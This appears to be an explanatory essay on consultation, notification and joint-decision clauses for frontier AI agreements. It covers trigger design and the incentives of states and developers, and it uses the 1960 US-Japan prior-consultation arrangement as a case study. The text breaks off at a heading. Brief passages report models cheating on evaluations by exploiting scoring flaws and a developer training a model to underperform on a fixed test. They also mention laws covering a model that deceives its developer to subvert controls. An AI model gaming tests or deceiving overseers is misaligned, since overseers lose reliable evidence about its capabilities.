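# Consultation duties, notification triggers and joint-decision clauses in agreements on frontier AI

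## What the clauses ask, and what it means for them to bind

Notification duties, consultation duties and joint-decision clauses limit how freely a party to an agreement may act on its own. States have long included them in alliances, arms-control treaties and agreements on shared rivers, mostly where one party controls something that could harm the others or draw them into a war. Researchers now propose similar provisions for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals that had appeared since 2023.

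A few companies (the developers) train these models, and foreign governments have little say in what happens to them. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company disabled both models for all its customers, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Semafor's *White House's Anthropic block set to dominate G7* described alarm among Western allies. A clause in an agreement could give such governments a say, but only if it can bind a state or developer that would rather decide alone.

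### Telling, discussing, agreeing

A notification duty obliges a party to tell the others that a defined event has happened or is about to happen. It does not change who makes the decision. For example, under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies the rules for making, keeping and ending treaties, two states that want to modify a multilateral treaty between themselves must normally notify the other parties of their intention. In AI, the incident channel that Washington announced with Beijing in September 2026 could carry such notices.

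A consultation duty requires more. The acting party must discuss the matter with the others in good faith, but it keeps the final decision. For example, a state that plans a dam and owes its downstream neighbour consultation must hear the neighbour's objections while the plans can still change, but it may then build the dam anyway.

Under a joint-decision clause, a party may not act without the consent of one or more others, so each of those others holds a veto. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, for example, Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against third parties without each other's consent. The AI treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend comes close to this arrangement, because it would give an international network of AI safety institutes (the government bodies that test models) authority to pause development when they judge the risks unacceptable.

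### One clause and its parts

Real agreements mix these duties. In an invented example, states A, B and C agree that A will notify the others within 72 hours of a model made in A crossing a threshold, will consult them, and will not allow external deployment for 30 days without their consent. D, a developer in A, has just trained such a model and wants to release it at once.

Any clause of this sort has eight parts, whether or not its drafters thought about all of them.

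| Part | What it fixes | In the A-B-C clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | The party that must act or hold back | State A |
| To whom | The parties that can complain of a breach | States B and C |
| Trigger | The event or finding that sets the duty in motion | A model made in A crosses a threshold |
| Deadline | How soon the party must act | 72 hours for the notice, none for the consultation |
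| Disclosure | What the party must reveal | Not stated |
| Standstill | What may not happen meanwhile | External deployment, for 30 days, unless B and C consent |
| Exceptions | When the duty falls away | None |
| Consequence of breach | What follows if the party fails | Not stated |

The blank entries leave A with discretion. With no rule on what to disclose, A could send one line saying that a model has crossed the threshold, and B and C would have nothing to consult about. The text also doesn't specify whether the 72 hours run from the crossing or from when A learns of it, and D's engineers will normally know before A does. It doesn't specify when the 30 days start, either. If they run from the crossing and A uses all of its 72 hours, B and C have 27 days left.

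The clause also gives B and C less power than it seems to. They can block the release for 30 days, or shorten the wait by consenting, but from day 31 A may let D release the model over their objections. B and C then have only whatever they achieved through consultation. A drafter who wanted a full joint-decision clause would remove the 30-day limit.

Both numbers have counterparts in real rules, described in *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models, sets a window of about 72 hours for reporting serious incidents. A US executive order of June 2026 directed federal agencies to design a framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. But that framework is voluntary,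 and the order rejects any requirement of official clearance. The access also goes to the developer's own government, which is much easier to accept than a wait at the discretion of two foreign governments.

### Why deployment is the point of dispute

Deployment means putting a model to use. It is external when outside users get the model, even if they are only a few selected customers, and internal when only the developer's own staff and systems use it. Anthropic had given Mythos to selected organisations in more than 15 countries before the June order so that they could scan their own systems for weaknesses, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. Under the A-B-C clause, each of those organisations would have had to wait.

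A 30-day wait deprives D of a month's revenue from its best product while competitors catch up. A loses tax revenue, prestige and perhaps military advantage. The stakes differ greatly between countries. Semafor put the valuation under discussion for Mistral, France's leading AI company, at about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of the estimate for Anthropic. If B and C resemble France, they give up much less by agreeing to delays because they have few models to delay.

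But the danger extends beyond A. Cybersecurity experts in the Reuters report feared that Mythos could greatly speed up attacks on banks' computer systems, and a bank in B is as exposed as a bank in A. Scholefield and colleagues found that researchers gave both the spread of AI-related harm across borders and the risk that competition can push states to neglect safety as reasons for preferring international agreements to national rules.

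A little algebra shows where the conflict lies. Let G be what A and D together lose if the release waits 30 days. Let H be the expected harm, across all three states, that 30 days of checks would prevent, and let s be the share of H that would fall in A. If A decides alone and counts only its own losses, it waits when sH is greater than G. If the three count everyone's losses, they wait when H is greater than G. The clause has work to do in the band between:

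sH < G < H

In a made-up example, waiting costs A $2 billion and prevents $5 billion of expected harm, 30% of it in A. Waiting would spare A only $1.5 billion of that harm, so A releases, leaving the three states together $3 billion worse off than if it had waited. D probably bears a smaller share of the harm than A does, so it may want to release even when its government would hold back.

This is too simple in at least two ways. Nobody can measure H for a real model with any confidence, and a developer that believes its safeguards work will estimate it at near zero. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, saying that its safeguards reduced the risks of Fable 5 to the level of models already on the market. B and C would also lose something by waiting. Diplomats told Reuters that G7 governments were discussing wider access to American models, which could help them build better cyber defences.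 A government that wants such access might consent on day two, or ask for an exception that gives its own security agencies early access.

The A-B-C clause does not cover internal deployment, so D may use the model throughout the 30 days to write code, run experiments and help train the next model. This exemption makes the clause easier for A to accept, since D loses sales but keeps much of its technical lead. It also leaves some of the danger unaddressed. The critical incidents that GCSP wants companies to report include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a significant loss of control, and both can happen before any customer uses the model.

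### Binding in law

A clause is legally binding when breaking it is a legal wrong for which the party is responsible. Whether the A-B-C clause is legally binding depends on the kind of agreement that contains it.

A clause in a treaty that is in force binds the parties, who must perform it in good faith. The United Nations convention on the law of treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation", so even a memorandum can be a treaty if the states meant to create legal obligations. A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. If a fourth state, E, stays out, a developer in E can release what it likes without anyone breaching the treaty. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law.

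A political commitment is a published promise that its makers do not intend to be legally enforceable. If A, B and C had put the same words into a non-binding summit declaration, A could let D release on the first day without committing a legal wrong, though B and C might be furious. Such agreements are becoming common. Hollis's *IAJC Guidelines on Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* traces the guidelines, written by a committee of jurists in the Organization of American States, to 2016, when foreign-ministry lawyers noticed growing numbers of both non-binding agreements and agreements concluded by individual ministries. An AI agreement could easily begin that way, between two safety institutes.

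The law here is not quite settled. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, is studying non-binding agreements. Its inquiry, which Forteau (2024) opened in *First report on non-legally binding international agreements*, includes the legal effects these agreements may still have. Fife (2026) reported in *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee* that by June 2026 the Commission's drafting committee had adopted five draft conclusions, but only provisionally.

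D is a party to neither kind of agreement. A company cannot join a treaty between states, and it shares in a political commitment only if it signs one. Otherwise, D has the duty only when a domestic law imposes it. If A joins the treaty and then finds that it has no legal power to stop D, A is still in breach once D releases, because a state may not use its own law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty. D has breached no obligation. A state that does have the domestic power can act quickly. Anthropic received its June order at 5:21 in the afternoon and announced the same day that it was complying. That order came from the Commerce Department, as a US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and no treaty was involved.

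### Binding in effect

A clause is binding in effect when it changes what a party does when that party would rather act alone. In the terms above, it has to restrain A when sH < G < H. The clause has not been tested if A waits 30 days because its own officials are worried about the model, or if D was not ready to release that month anyway.

A clause can bind in law and still fail this test. Consultation is the obvious case, since A can listen to B and C in good faith for a week, change nothing, and still have kept its promise. The remedies for an outright breach are weak as well. Suppose A lets D release the model on day five. Under the United Nations convention, B and C may jointly suspend or end the treaty if the breach is material, meaning that it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. But this releases A from the promise they wanted it to keep. The process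 is also slow, because B and C must notify A of their plan and, except in cases of special urgency, allow at least three months for objections. If A objects, another 12 months can pass before either side can start the convention's conciliation procedure. By then D will have replaced the model. The convention lets parties write their own consequences for a breach into a treaty, and a 30-day standstill needs a consequence that takes effect within 30 days.

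Conversely, a political commitment could in principle bind in effect if A had enough to lose by breaking it. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper on how states might make credible promises about the AI systems they deploy, raises the possibility that middle powers could make access to their markets conditional on AI systems meeting certain standards. If B and C together bought a third of what D sells, A might have more reason to comply with their unenforceable declaration than with many treaties.

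Either way, B and C have to know that something has happened. The same paper lists intrusive monitoring among the main obstacles to AI treaties, because inspection can expose secrets that states want to protect. It leaves aside AI systems deployed by private actors such as D. If D runs the tests, keeps the results and reports to A that its model is just under the threshold, the 72 hours never start.

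## How triggers are defined and who declares them

In the A-B-C clause, the duties begin when a model "crosses a threshold". This wording doesn't specify what A should measure or who decides that D's model has crossed the threshold. Drafters of AI rules have tried four kinds of trigger: the computation used in training, the model's performance on tests, harmful incidents, and the judgement of an expert panel.

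### Training compute

Engineers measure the computation used to train a model by counting arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). More computation generally produces a more capable model, and the developer knows roughly how much it will use before anyone can test the model.

The European Union's AI Act uses this number to trigger a notification duty. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as a model with "systemic risk" unless its provider, the company that puts it on the EU market, shows otherwise. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The notice can therefore fall due during training or before it starts. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of part of the Act's preamble,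 explains the rule by noting that developers allocate computing resources before a training run.

A provider may argue in its notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra obligations, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, apply from the moment the model met the threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the provider doesn't notify, the Commission may designate the model on its own initiative once it learns of it. Article 52 does not oblige the provider to hold the model back while the Commission decides, so in the terms used here it imposes a notification duty without a standstill.

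Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on AI far smarter than humans, proposed much lower thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, with approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Under the version for general readers, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), a state would have to report any run between those thresholds before it starts, and hand over all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP.

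Scher and colleagues propose such low thresholds because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they think a threshold that is too high would do far more damage than one that is too low. The consequences for industry would be severe, since new training runs the size of some existing models would be illegal. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Neither model's training compute would by itself trigger the EU notice.

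The main advantage of a compute trigger is that outsiders can check it. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and inspectors who know where the chips are can monitor their use without having to judge the model. The weakness is that FLOP measure only what went into a model, while B and C concern what came out. The Commission itself has called training compute an "imperfect proxy", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

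The proxy also gets worse every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold annually. If that continues, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take 10^22 in a little over four years. Developers could then produce what the MIRI draft now bans, using training runs that the draft leaves free of any oversight. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years' progress at the usual rate. This is one reason the MIRI team also wants to restrict research on algorithms.

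Someone therefore has to keep updating the thresholds. In the EU, the Commission must adjust the threshold when technology requires it. Under the MIRI draft, the head of a new international agency could change the thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk, subject to later approval by the agency's council.

A developer may also be able to keep the count low, for example by training an existing model further. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The MIRI draft is much stricter, with a separate ban on any further training above 10^23 FLOP. Developers can also train with less precise arithmetic, so the draft counts either the total operations or their equivalent in a standard number format, whichever is higher. Neither regime's training threshold counts the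 computation that a finished model uses to work through a problem, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge is becoming another way to improve performance.

### Tested capability

A trigger based on tests is tied more directly to the danger. Several developers publish safety frameworks that define levels of dangerous capability and promise stronger safeguards at each level. OpenAI's framework has a High level and a Critical level above it. On 7 August 2026 the company said it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in its GPT-6 Astra model, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September it classed Astra as Critical, a decision it described in *Path to Astra* (2026).

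Suppose D had made both announcements under the A-B-C clause. The 72 hours would start on 1 September if the trigger is a finding that the model has crossed the threshold, but on 7 August if the trigger is that the developer can no longer rule this out. The two dates are 25 days apart, almost as long as the whole standstill. B and C would prefer the earlier date, but the looser wording has a drawback for them too. As models become too capable for the available tests, a cautious developer can rule out less and less, and a trigger that fires for every new model soon becomes uninformative.

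In both announcements, OpenAI judged its own model using tests it chose itself. This matters because reasonable people can test the same model and get very different results.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs tests of reasoning, published two very different scores for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. A model takes the test through a harness, the software that presents each puzzle, manages the model's memory and passes on its moves. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness. On the same day, it scored 99.9% on another harness with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed.

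ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, but a test that did would have the same problem. If the threshold in the A-B-C clause were 80%, A could truthfully report Astra as well below it or far above it, depending on the harness. The foundation treats the standard harness as the fair basis for comparing models from different companies. For a safety trigger, though, the higher score is the relevant one, because B and C have to worry about what a customer or a thief could do with the model, and those people will use the best harness they can get.

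Whether a trigger fires depends just as much on how a test is scored. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. Models sometimes cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating. A trigger set at 40 hours, about one working week, would fire under the two higher estimates but not the lowest. METR does not consider the figures robust.

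A model that cheats on a test hasn't shown that it can do the task, which is a reason not to count its success. But a model's ability to get around the rules is itself worrying, and a government might well want to hear about it. If the clause doesn't specify whether such a success counts, whoever runs the test will decide, probably after seeing the results.

A drafter can therefore write the test, the harness, the number of attempts and the scoring rule into an annex. This removes much of A's discretion, but the annex would need constant revision. Because the test is fixed, D could also train the model to do badly on it. The parties would still need to know that D had followed the procedure. According to Just Security, a law and policy publication, there is currently no credible mechanism for verifying claims about capabilities, training runs or safety measures.

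### Incidents

The parties can tie a trigger to an incident that has already happened instead of to an estimate of what a model might do. Much then depends on how serious the incident must be, even though incident triggers sound more objective than capability triggers.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined the definitions in the EU AI Act and in SB 53, California's law on frontier models. In most cases, both laws require that harm has already occurred. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights qualifies as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The developer can see the theft but not what the thieves do next on their own computers, perhaps in another country, so by the time anyone confirms the harm, it may be too late to contain it. Gomez and colleagues found that the only trigger in either law that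 clearly works without confirmed harm is SB 53's coverage of a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert controls.

The International Health Regulations have an older and better rule, under which a state must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues argue for a similar rule for AI incidents when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single actor can see both the risk and the resulting harm. They would apply it to AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control over a model.

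Those three urgent conditions are part of a longer procedure for deciding when an AI incident calls for an international response. An assessor first asks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether existing rules exclude it, as they may for military uses. If any of the three conditions is present, the incident goes straight to international coordination. Otherwise the assessor groups it with earlier incidents that share a root cause and rates the harm on a five-level scale. Severe harm (level 4 or above) that states can contain only by working together also calls for coordination. So that the decision doesn't rest on severity alone, the assessor also considers irreversible damage with effects in other countries, and near misses that reveal a weakness in other systems. A near miss leads to an alert, which means sharing information or offering help.

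The researchers tried this procedure on ten incidents. It escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. The escalated cases included a state-sponsored cyber-espionage operation and non-consensual deepfakes made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 such images an hour. No single image would reach the severe level, so a rule that assesses incidents one by one would miss the case, but the procedure caught it by grouping related incidents. European financial regulation already requires banks to add up related computer failures in this way.

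Ten cases that the researchers chose themselves can't show how often the procedure would err, especially since there is no agreed list of incidents that deserved an international response. They are more useful for finding rules that an assessor can't apply. For example, one EU category covers infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights, which a developer's engineers would struggle to recognise in their data within days. By contrast, SB 53's catastrophic thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, are clear but leave out a great deal of serious harm.

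Some harms are ongoing, with no starting point that could serve as a trigger. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger based on the mere existence of such harm would always be active. They propose an approach from fraud monitoring, in which banks tolerate a baseline of losses and act when losses rise abnormally. Two governments would first have to agree on the baseline, which may be harder than agreeing on the clause.

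A clause triggered only by a developer's report would miss incidents that developers don't detect. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and that intelligence agencies and journalists uncovered them.

Other proposals focus on preparation. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends that governments define unacceptable harms in advance. If a foreign link seems plausible, it also recommends that they open a technical channel to foreign counterparts before publicly blaming anyone. Chatham House, a London policy institute, favours ready-made commitments for particular kinds of crisis, because states that had to improvise everything would probably be too slow.

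An incident trigger would often come too late for the A-B-C clause, because the standstill is meant to delay external deployment and many incidents happen only after that. But if stolen weights or a loss of control also triggered the clause, it would cover some of the danger that the exemption for internal deployment leaves out.

### Expert panels

If every measurement is open to dispute, the parties could ask people they trust to judge the measurements together. A work-in-progress note from Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that a panel of leading experts decide whether an "intelligence explosion" has begun, meaning a period in which AI greatly speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI. The panel would use technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators as guidelines. The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier development for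 one month if the panel decided that the explosion had begun, and to host a convention on how to govern what comes next. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

Expert panels are harder to game than a single benchmark. D can tune a model to score 79% on a test with a threshold of 80%, but experts who see both that score and a sudden jump in D's internal use of the model can judge for themselves whether the trigger has been met. They can also disregard a test that is no longer informative, without waiting for the parties to amend an annex.

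Forethought wants the finding to come early enough that no country has yet gained far more power than the rest, but late enough that politicians can see the change coming. If progress were very fast, the convention might meet when the explosion was already well under way, so the note suggests arranging for the pause to start immediately. A comment beneath the note raises the opposite possibility, that experts might declare an explosion because AI had met some benchmark, even though no explosion was happening. The note doesn't settle who would appoint the panel. If the United States chose the experts and could replace them, their finding would offer other countries much less protection.

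The EU has an expert panel with a narrower role. The Commission appointed 60 independent experts for two-year terms to advise on enforcing the AI Act, including on systemic risk and the classification of models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model below the compute threshold. The Commission then decides whether to designate the model as one with systemic risk, based on its listed criteria, which include capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools.

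### When the party that owes the duty decides

A self-judged trigger counts as met only when the party that would bear the duty says so. It can fail even if that party is honest and has tested carefully. The following example uses invented numbers.

Before any test, there is a 5% chance that D's new model is dangerous. The test flags 90% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and 10% of safe ones (its false-alarm rate). Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 45 of them. The other 950 would be safe, and the test would flag 95 of those. So 45 of the 140 flagged models are dangerous, and a positive result raises the probability from 5% to about 32%.

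D's model tests positive. Let L be the harm that a dangerous model would do across all three states if D released it at once, and let C be the cost of the delay that follows a notice. Assume that the delay would prevent all of the harm. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, notifying pays when

pL > C, or p > C/L

Suppose L is 5C. The threshold for the three states together is then 1/5, or 20%, so at 32% they should want the notice and the delay. But A bears only 40% of the harm, or 2C, while A and D together bear the whole cost of the delay. A therefore sets its threshold at C/2C, or 50%, and does not give notice.

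The expected harm H is 0.32 × 5C, or about 1.6C, and A's share of it is 0.64C. The delay costs C, which lies between the two, so the conflict sH < G < H also arises here, where the harm is uncertain.

A can truthfully say that the model is probably safe, since about two in three positive results are false alarms. If the clause makes notification depend on whether A itself considers the threshold crossed, B and C will find it very hard to prove bad faith, even if they eventually see the test results.

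A positive result on another test could change A's mind. If that test had the same error rates as the first and erred independently of it, the result would raise the probability from 32% to 81%, well above A's threshold. Two runs on the same faulty test harness would not be independent. D also has a strong reason to discourage another test if a positive result would cost it a month's sales.

Lowering the cost of a notice would also work. A would give notice if the delay cost it less than 0.64C. If the cost grows evenly with time, a standstill of 19 days instead of 30 would be short enough, assuming that 19 days are still enough to prevent the harm. The heavier the consequence B and C attach to a self-judged trigger, the less likely A is to declare it. B and C could also penalize concealment. Silence saves A 0.36C in this example, so if they would detect it half the time, the penalty has to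 exceed about 0.7C.

### Who may declare the trigger

Suppose instead that D or B makes the declaration, with the same numbers. D bears 10% of the harm and 80% of the cost of delay (both included in A's totals), while B bears 30% of the harm and none of the cost. Each would set its threshold where its own expected benefit from the delay equals its own cost.

| Who declares | Share of the harm | Share of the cost | Declares when the probability exceeds | At 32% |
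|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10% | 80% | 160% | Silent |
| A, including D | 40% | 100% | 50% | Silent |
| B | 30% | None | 0% | Declares |
| A body that counts everyone's losses | 100% | 100% | 20% | Declares |

No test result can persuade D to report, because a probability cannot exceed 100%, so D would stay silent even if it knew that its model was dangerous. The example is too pessimistic about real companies, which worry about lawsuits and their reputation, and whose staff may care about preventing harm for its own sake. OpenAI did announce its finding on Astra. Still, the example gives B and C good reason not to let the whole clause depend on D's report.

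B, by contrast, would declare the trigger too early. It would do so before any test, at a probability of 5%, when the delay costs C and prevents only 0.25C of expected harm. If any party may start the standstill, a government can use it on the slightest suspicion, or to hold back a foreign competitor while its own companies catch up. A is unlikely to sign such a clause without a protection such as a requirement that B produce evidence.

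The table also suggests a remedy that drafters might overlook, which is to share the cost of delay. Any party will set the threshold at 20% if its share of the cost equals its share of the harm. B and C could each agree to pay 30% of what the delay costs A and D. A would then bear 40% of both the harm and the cost, and would notify at the same point as an impartial body. B and C would also benefit, at least in this example, because together they would pay 0.6C to avoid an expected harm of about 0.96C. The arrangement would be hard to defend politically, since taxpayers in B would be compensating one of the richest companies in A for not releasing a dangerous product. A would also have an incentive to exaggerate the cost.

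An outside body needs no such payment, but it needs information and some power to act on it. The EU has gone furthest in providing both. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. The provider still makes the initial notification. If it doesn't, the Commission can designate the model itself, and the provider can ask for a reassessment only after six months and with new reasons. Failing to notify would therefore delay D's obligations only until the Commission found out.

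The weak point is finding out whether a trigger has been met. Compute use leaves traces in chips and electricity, but a capability may show up only in tests that nobody outside D has run. To address this, the AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence outside testers should have, covered in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, and has sought expert advice on embedded evaluations in the Commission's *Call for participants*.

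Private parties can make a similar arrangement by contract. In 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an expert panel would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached artificial general intelligence. Such an arrangement is much harder to make between states. The Commission regulates companies that want to sell in its own market, whereas B and C would ask another government to let outsiders decide when its promise takes effect. Powerful states have usually kept that decision for themselves, as the United States did in its 1960 arrangement with Japan on prior consultation over certain military moves.

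## Prior consultation between the United States and Japan

The security treaty of 1951 let the United States base forces in Japan and send them into combat from there without asking the Japanese government. Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi wanted a more equal arrangement, and in January 1960 he secured a new treaty and an exchange of notes in which the United States accepted a duty of prior consultation. Over the next half-century the United States never requested a consultation, although its warships carried nuclear weapons into Japanese ports. The main reason was how the two governments interpreted the trigger for consultation.

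### Three triggering events

The notes required prior consultation on major changes in the deployment of US forces into Japan, major changes in their equipment, and the use of bases there for combat operations other than the defence of Japan. The Japanese government took a major change in deployment to mean roughly an army division, an air force unit of similar size or a naval task force, according to the full report of an expert panel that the Japanese foreign ministry appointed in 2009.

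The second item was about nuclear weapons, though the notes do not contain the word "nuclear". The American ambassador, Douglas MacArthur II, told the Japanese that Washington treated conventional and nuclear arms as a whole and couldn't single out nuclear arms.

MacArthur took his model from Britain, where a communiqué of 1952 made the emergency use of American bases a matter for "joint decision". In September 1958 he suggested to Pentagon officials that the Japanese might be persuaded to accept the British formula, "omitting joint decision and putting in joint consultation". Japan therefore got a weaker duty than Britain's, with no veto. It also could not check whether the duty had arisen, because only the United States knew what its ships carried, and since January 1958 its policy had been neither to confirm nor to deny the presence of nuclear weapons in any foreign country. In practice,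 the United States judged for itself whether the duty to consult had been triggered.

### "Introduction" and "entry"

On 6 January 1960, two weeks before the notes, MacArthur and Foreign Minister Aiichiro Fujiyama initialled a confidential record of discussion that explained what the notes meant. A copy survives with the Japanese foreign ministry's *核兵器の持ち込みに関する事前協議の件* (1963), an internal memo on prior consultation over nuclear weapons.

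Paragraph 2a of the record defined a major change in equipment as the "introduction into Japan of nuclear weapons", including medium- and long-range missiles, and the building of bases for them. Paragraph 2c provided that prior consultation would not affect "present procedures" for the entry of American warships into Japanese waters and ports. Under the old treaty, those ships had only to give notice, without revealing whether they carried nuclear weapons, and they could continue to do so if the procedures stayed the same.

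The US government read the two paragraphs together to mean that weapons placed or installed on Japanese soil were "introduced", while weapons that stayed on board a visiting ship were merely in transit. A US government summary from about June 1960, now held by the National Security Archive, a research library in Washington, lists visits by American ships and aircraft "regardless of their armament" among the matters that needed no consultation. Wampler (2009), who edited the archive's collection on the affair, notes that someone had crossed out "agreement" in a companion document and called these points an "interpretation".

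Tokyo told its public something else. While parliament, the Diet, was debating the treaty, the head of the defence agency said that a visit by nuclear-armed ships of the US Seventh Fleet would require consultation. The two readings differed like this:

| Event | Washington's reading | Tokyo's public reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons stored ashore | Consultation | Consultation |
| Nuclear-armed ship calls at a port | None | Consultation |
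| Nuclear-armed ship passes through Japanese waters | None | None in 1960, consultation from 1968 |
| Combat from Japanese bases after an attack on UN forces in Korea | None | Consultation |
| US units leave Japan for another area | None | None |

Japan consented to the Korean exception in advance, in a separate secret minute. The record exempted transfers out of Japan, so the United States could arguably move a unit to a base elsewhere and send it into combat from there without having to consult Japan.

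### How the question stayed open

The negotiators had considered port calls. When Admiral Arleigh Burke, chief of the US Navy, asked about ships with nuclear weapons in September 1958, MacArthur replied that the Japanese government "would never bring it up". He thought it best not to ask, because the answer would be a clear no. Later that month Washington told him to get Japan to confirm that such visits would continue outside the consultation formula. At the opening session on 4 October he told the Japanese only that current procedures, including those for the entry of warships, would continue, and did not mention nuclear weapons.

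The Japanese officials also knew about the problem. Three months before the talks, they had drafted a letter that would have required Japan's consent even for nuclear weapons on ships and aircraft that entered temporarily. They apparently never showed it to the Americans.

In April 1963, Ambassador Edwin Reischauer went through the English text of the record with Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira, who had no Japanese version. According to Reischauer's cable, as Wampler summarises it, Ohira noted that "introduction" in this sense did not cover weapons on ships in Japanese waters. Nine or ten days later, the foreign ministry recorded in its memo that the two governments had no separate agreement on what the word meant. Japan neither accepted the American definition nor asked Washington to change it.

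### Okinawa and the Midway

In the 1960s the United States still administered Okinawa, where its nuclear arsenal peaked at about 1,300 weapons in 1967. When President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Eisaku Sato agreed in November 1969 on the island's return, they also signed a secret minute committing Japan to approve if a grave emergency led the United States to request prior consultation on bringing nuclear weapons back. The minute left the duty to consult in place but settled the outcome years before any consultation could begin.

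The minute would probably not have been used. The next month a former American official, thought to be Morton Halperin, told a Japanese diplomat that in a real emergency the United States would send bombers from Guam or fire missiles from submarines, according to Jiji Press' *沖縄への核再持ち込み否定 元米高官、「密約」で見解* (2019). Sato also seems never to have passed the document on to his successors, and it turned up in his family home in 2009.

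A harder case arose in 1972, when the US Navy wanted to make Yokosuka, near Tokyo, the home port of the aircraft carrier USS Midway. Acting Secretary of State U. Alexis Johnson warned the Pentagon that even Japanese who accepted the existing arrangement would distinguish a periodic visit from a permanent base. He said public debate might force Tokyo to ask for consultation, and Washington would find it hard to refuse. This was unwelcome because "we have long felt it in our interest to avoid formal prior consultation". He added that the Japanese government had agreed because it was anxious to avoid responsibility for American actions.

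Defense Secretary Melvin Laird replied that basing a carrier in Japan was not a major change in deployment. On nuclear weapons he relied on the 1963 conversation, which no Japanese government had challenged since. Declassified documents described in Kristensen's *Japan Under the US Nuclear Umbrella* (1999) show that the State Department recommended taking the weapons off the ship, but the head of the navy rejected this as "operationally unacceptable". The Midway then used Yokosuka as its home port for two decades, so an exemption for ships passing through came to cover a ship based in Japan.

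### Silence as evidence

On 1 July 2009 Foreign Minister Hirofumi Nakasone told the Diet that the United States had never proposed prior consultation. Ota (2018), in *Conceptual Twist of Japanese Nuclear Policy*, knew of no announcement or report of such a proposal since then. There is therefore no known case of prior consultation from 1960 to at least the spring of 2018.

For decades Japanese ministers reassured the public that no nuclear weapon had entered Japan, because entry required prior consultation and the United States had not requested any. This argument works only if the United States would have requested consultation before bringing nuclear weapons in. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of visiting ships carry nuclear weapons and that the United States requests consultation for nine out of ten of those. A ship that arrives without a request then has only about a 9% chance of carrying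 nuclear weapons (0.05 divided by 0.55). If the United States never requests consultation for port calls, the chance remains 50%, even after fifty years without a request.

Japanese ministers had been told since at least 1963 how the United States interpreted the clause. In 1989, researchers obtained US Navy documents showing that the carrier Ticonderoga had brought nuclear weapons to Japan in 1965, but the government survived the scandal, according to Kristensen. The expert panel later called the government's explanations dishonest and said they shifted responsibility onto the United States.

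### The 2010 inquiry

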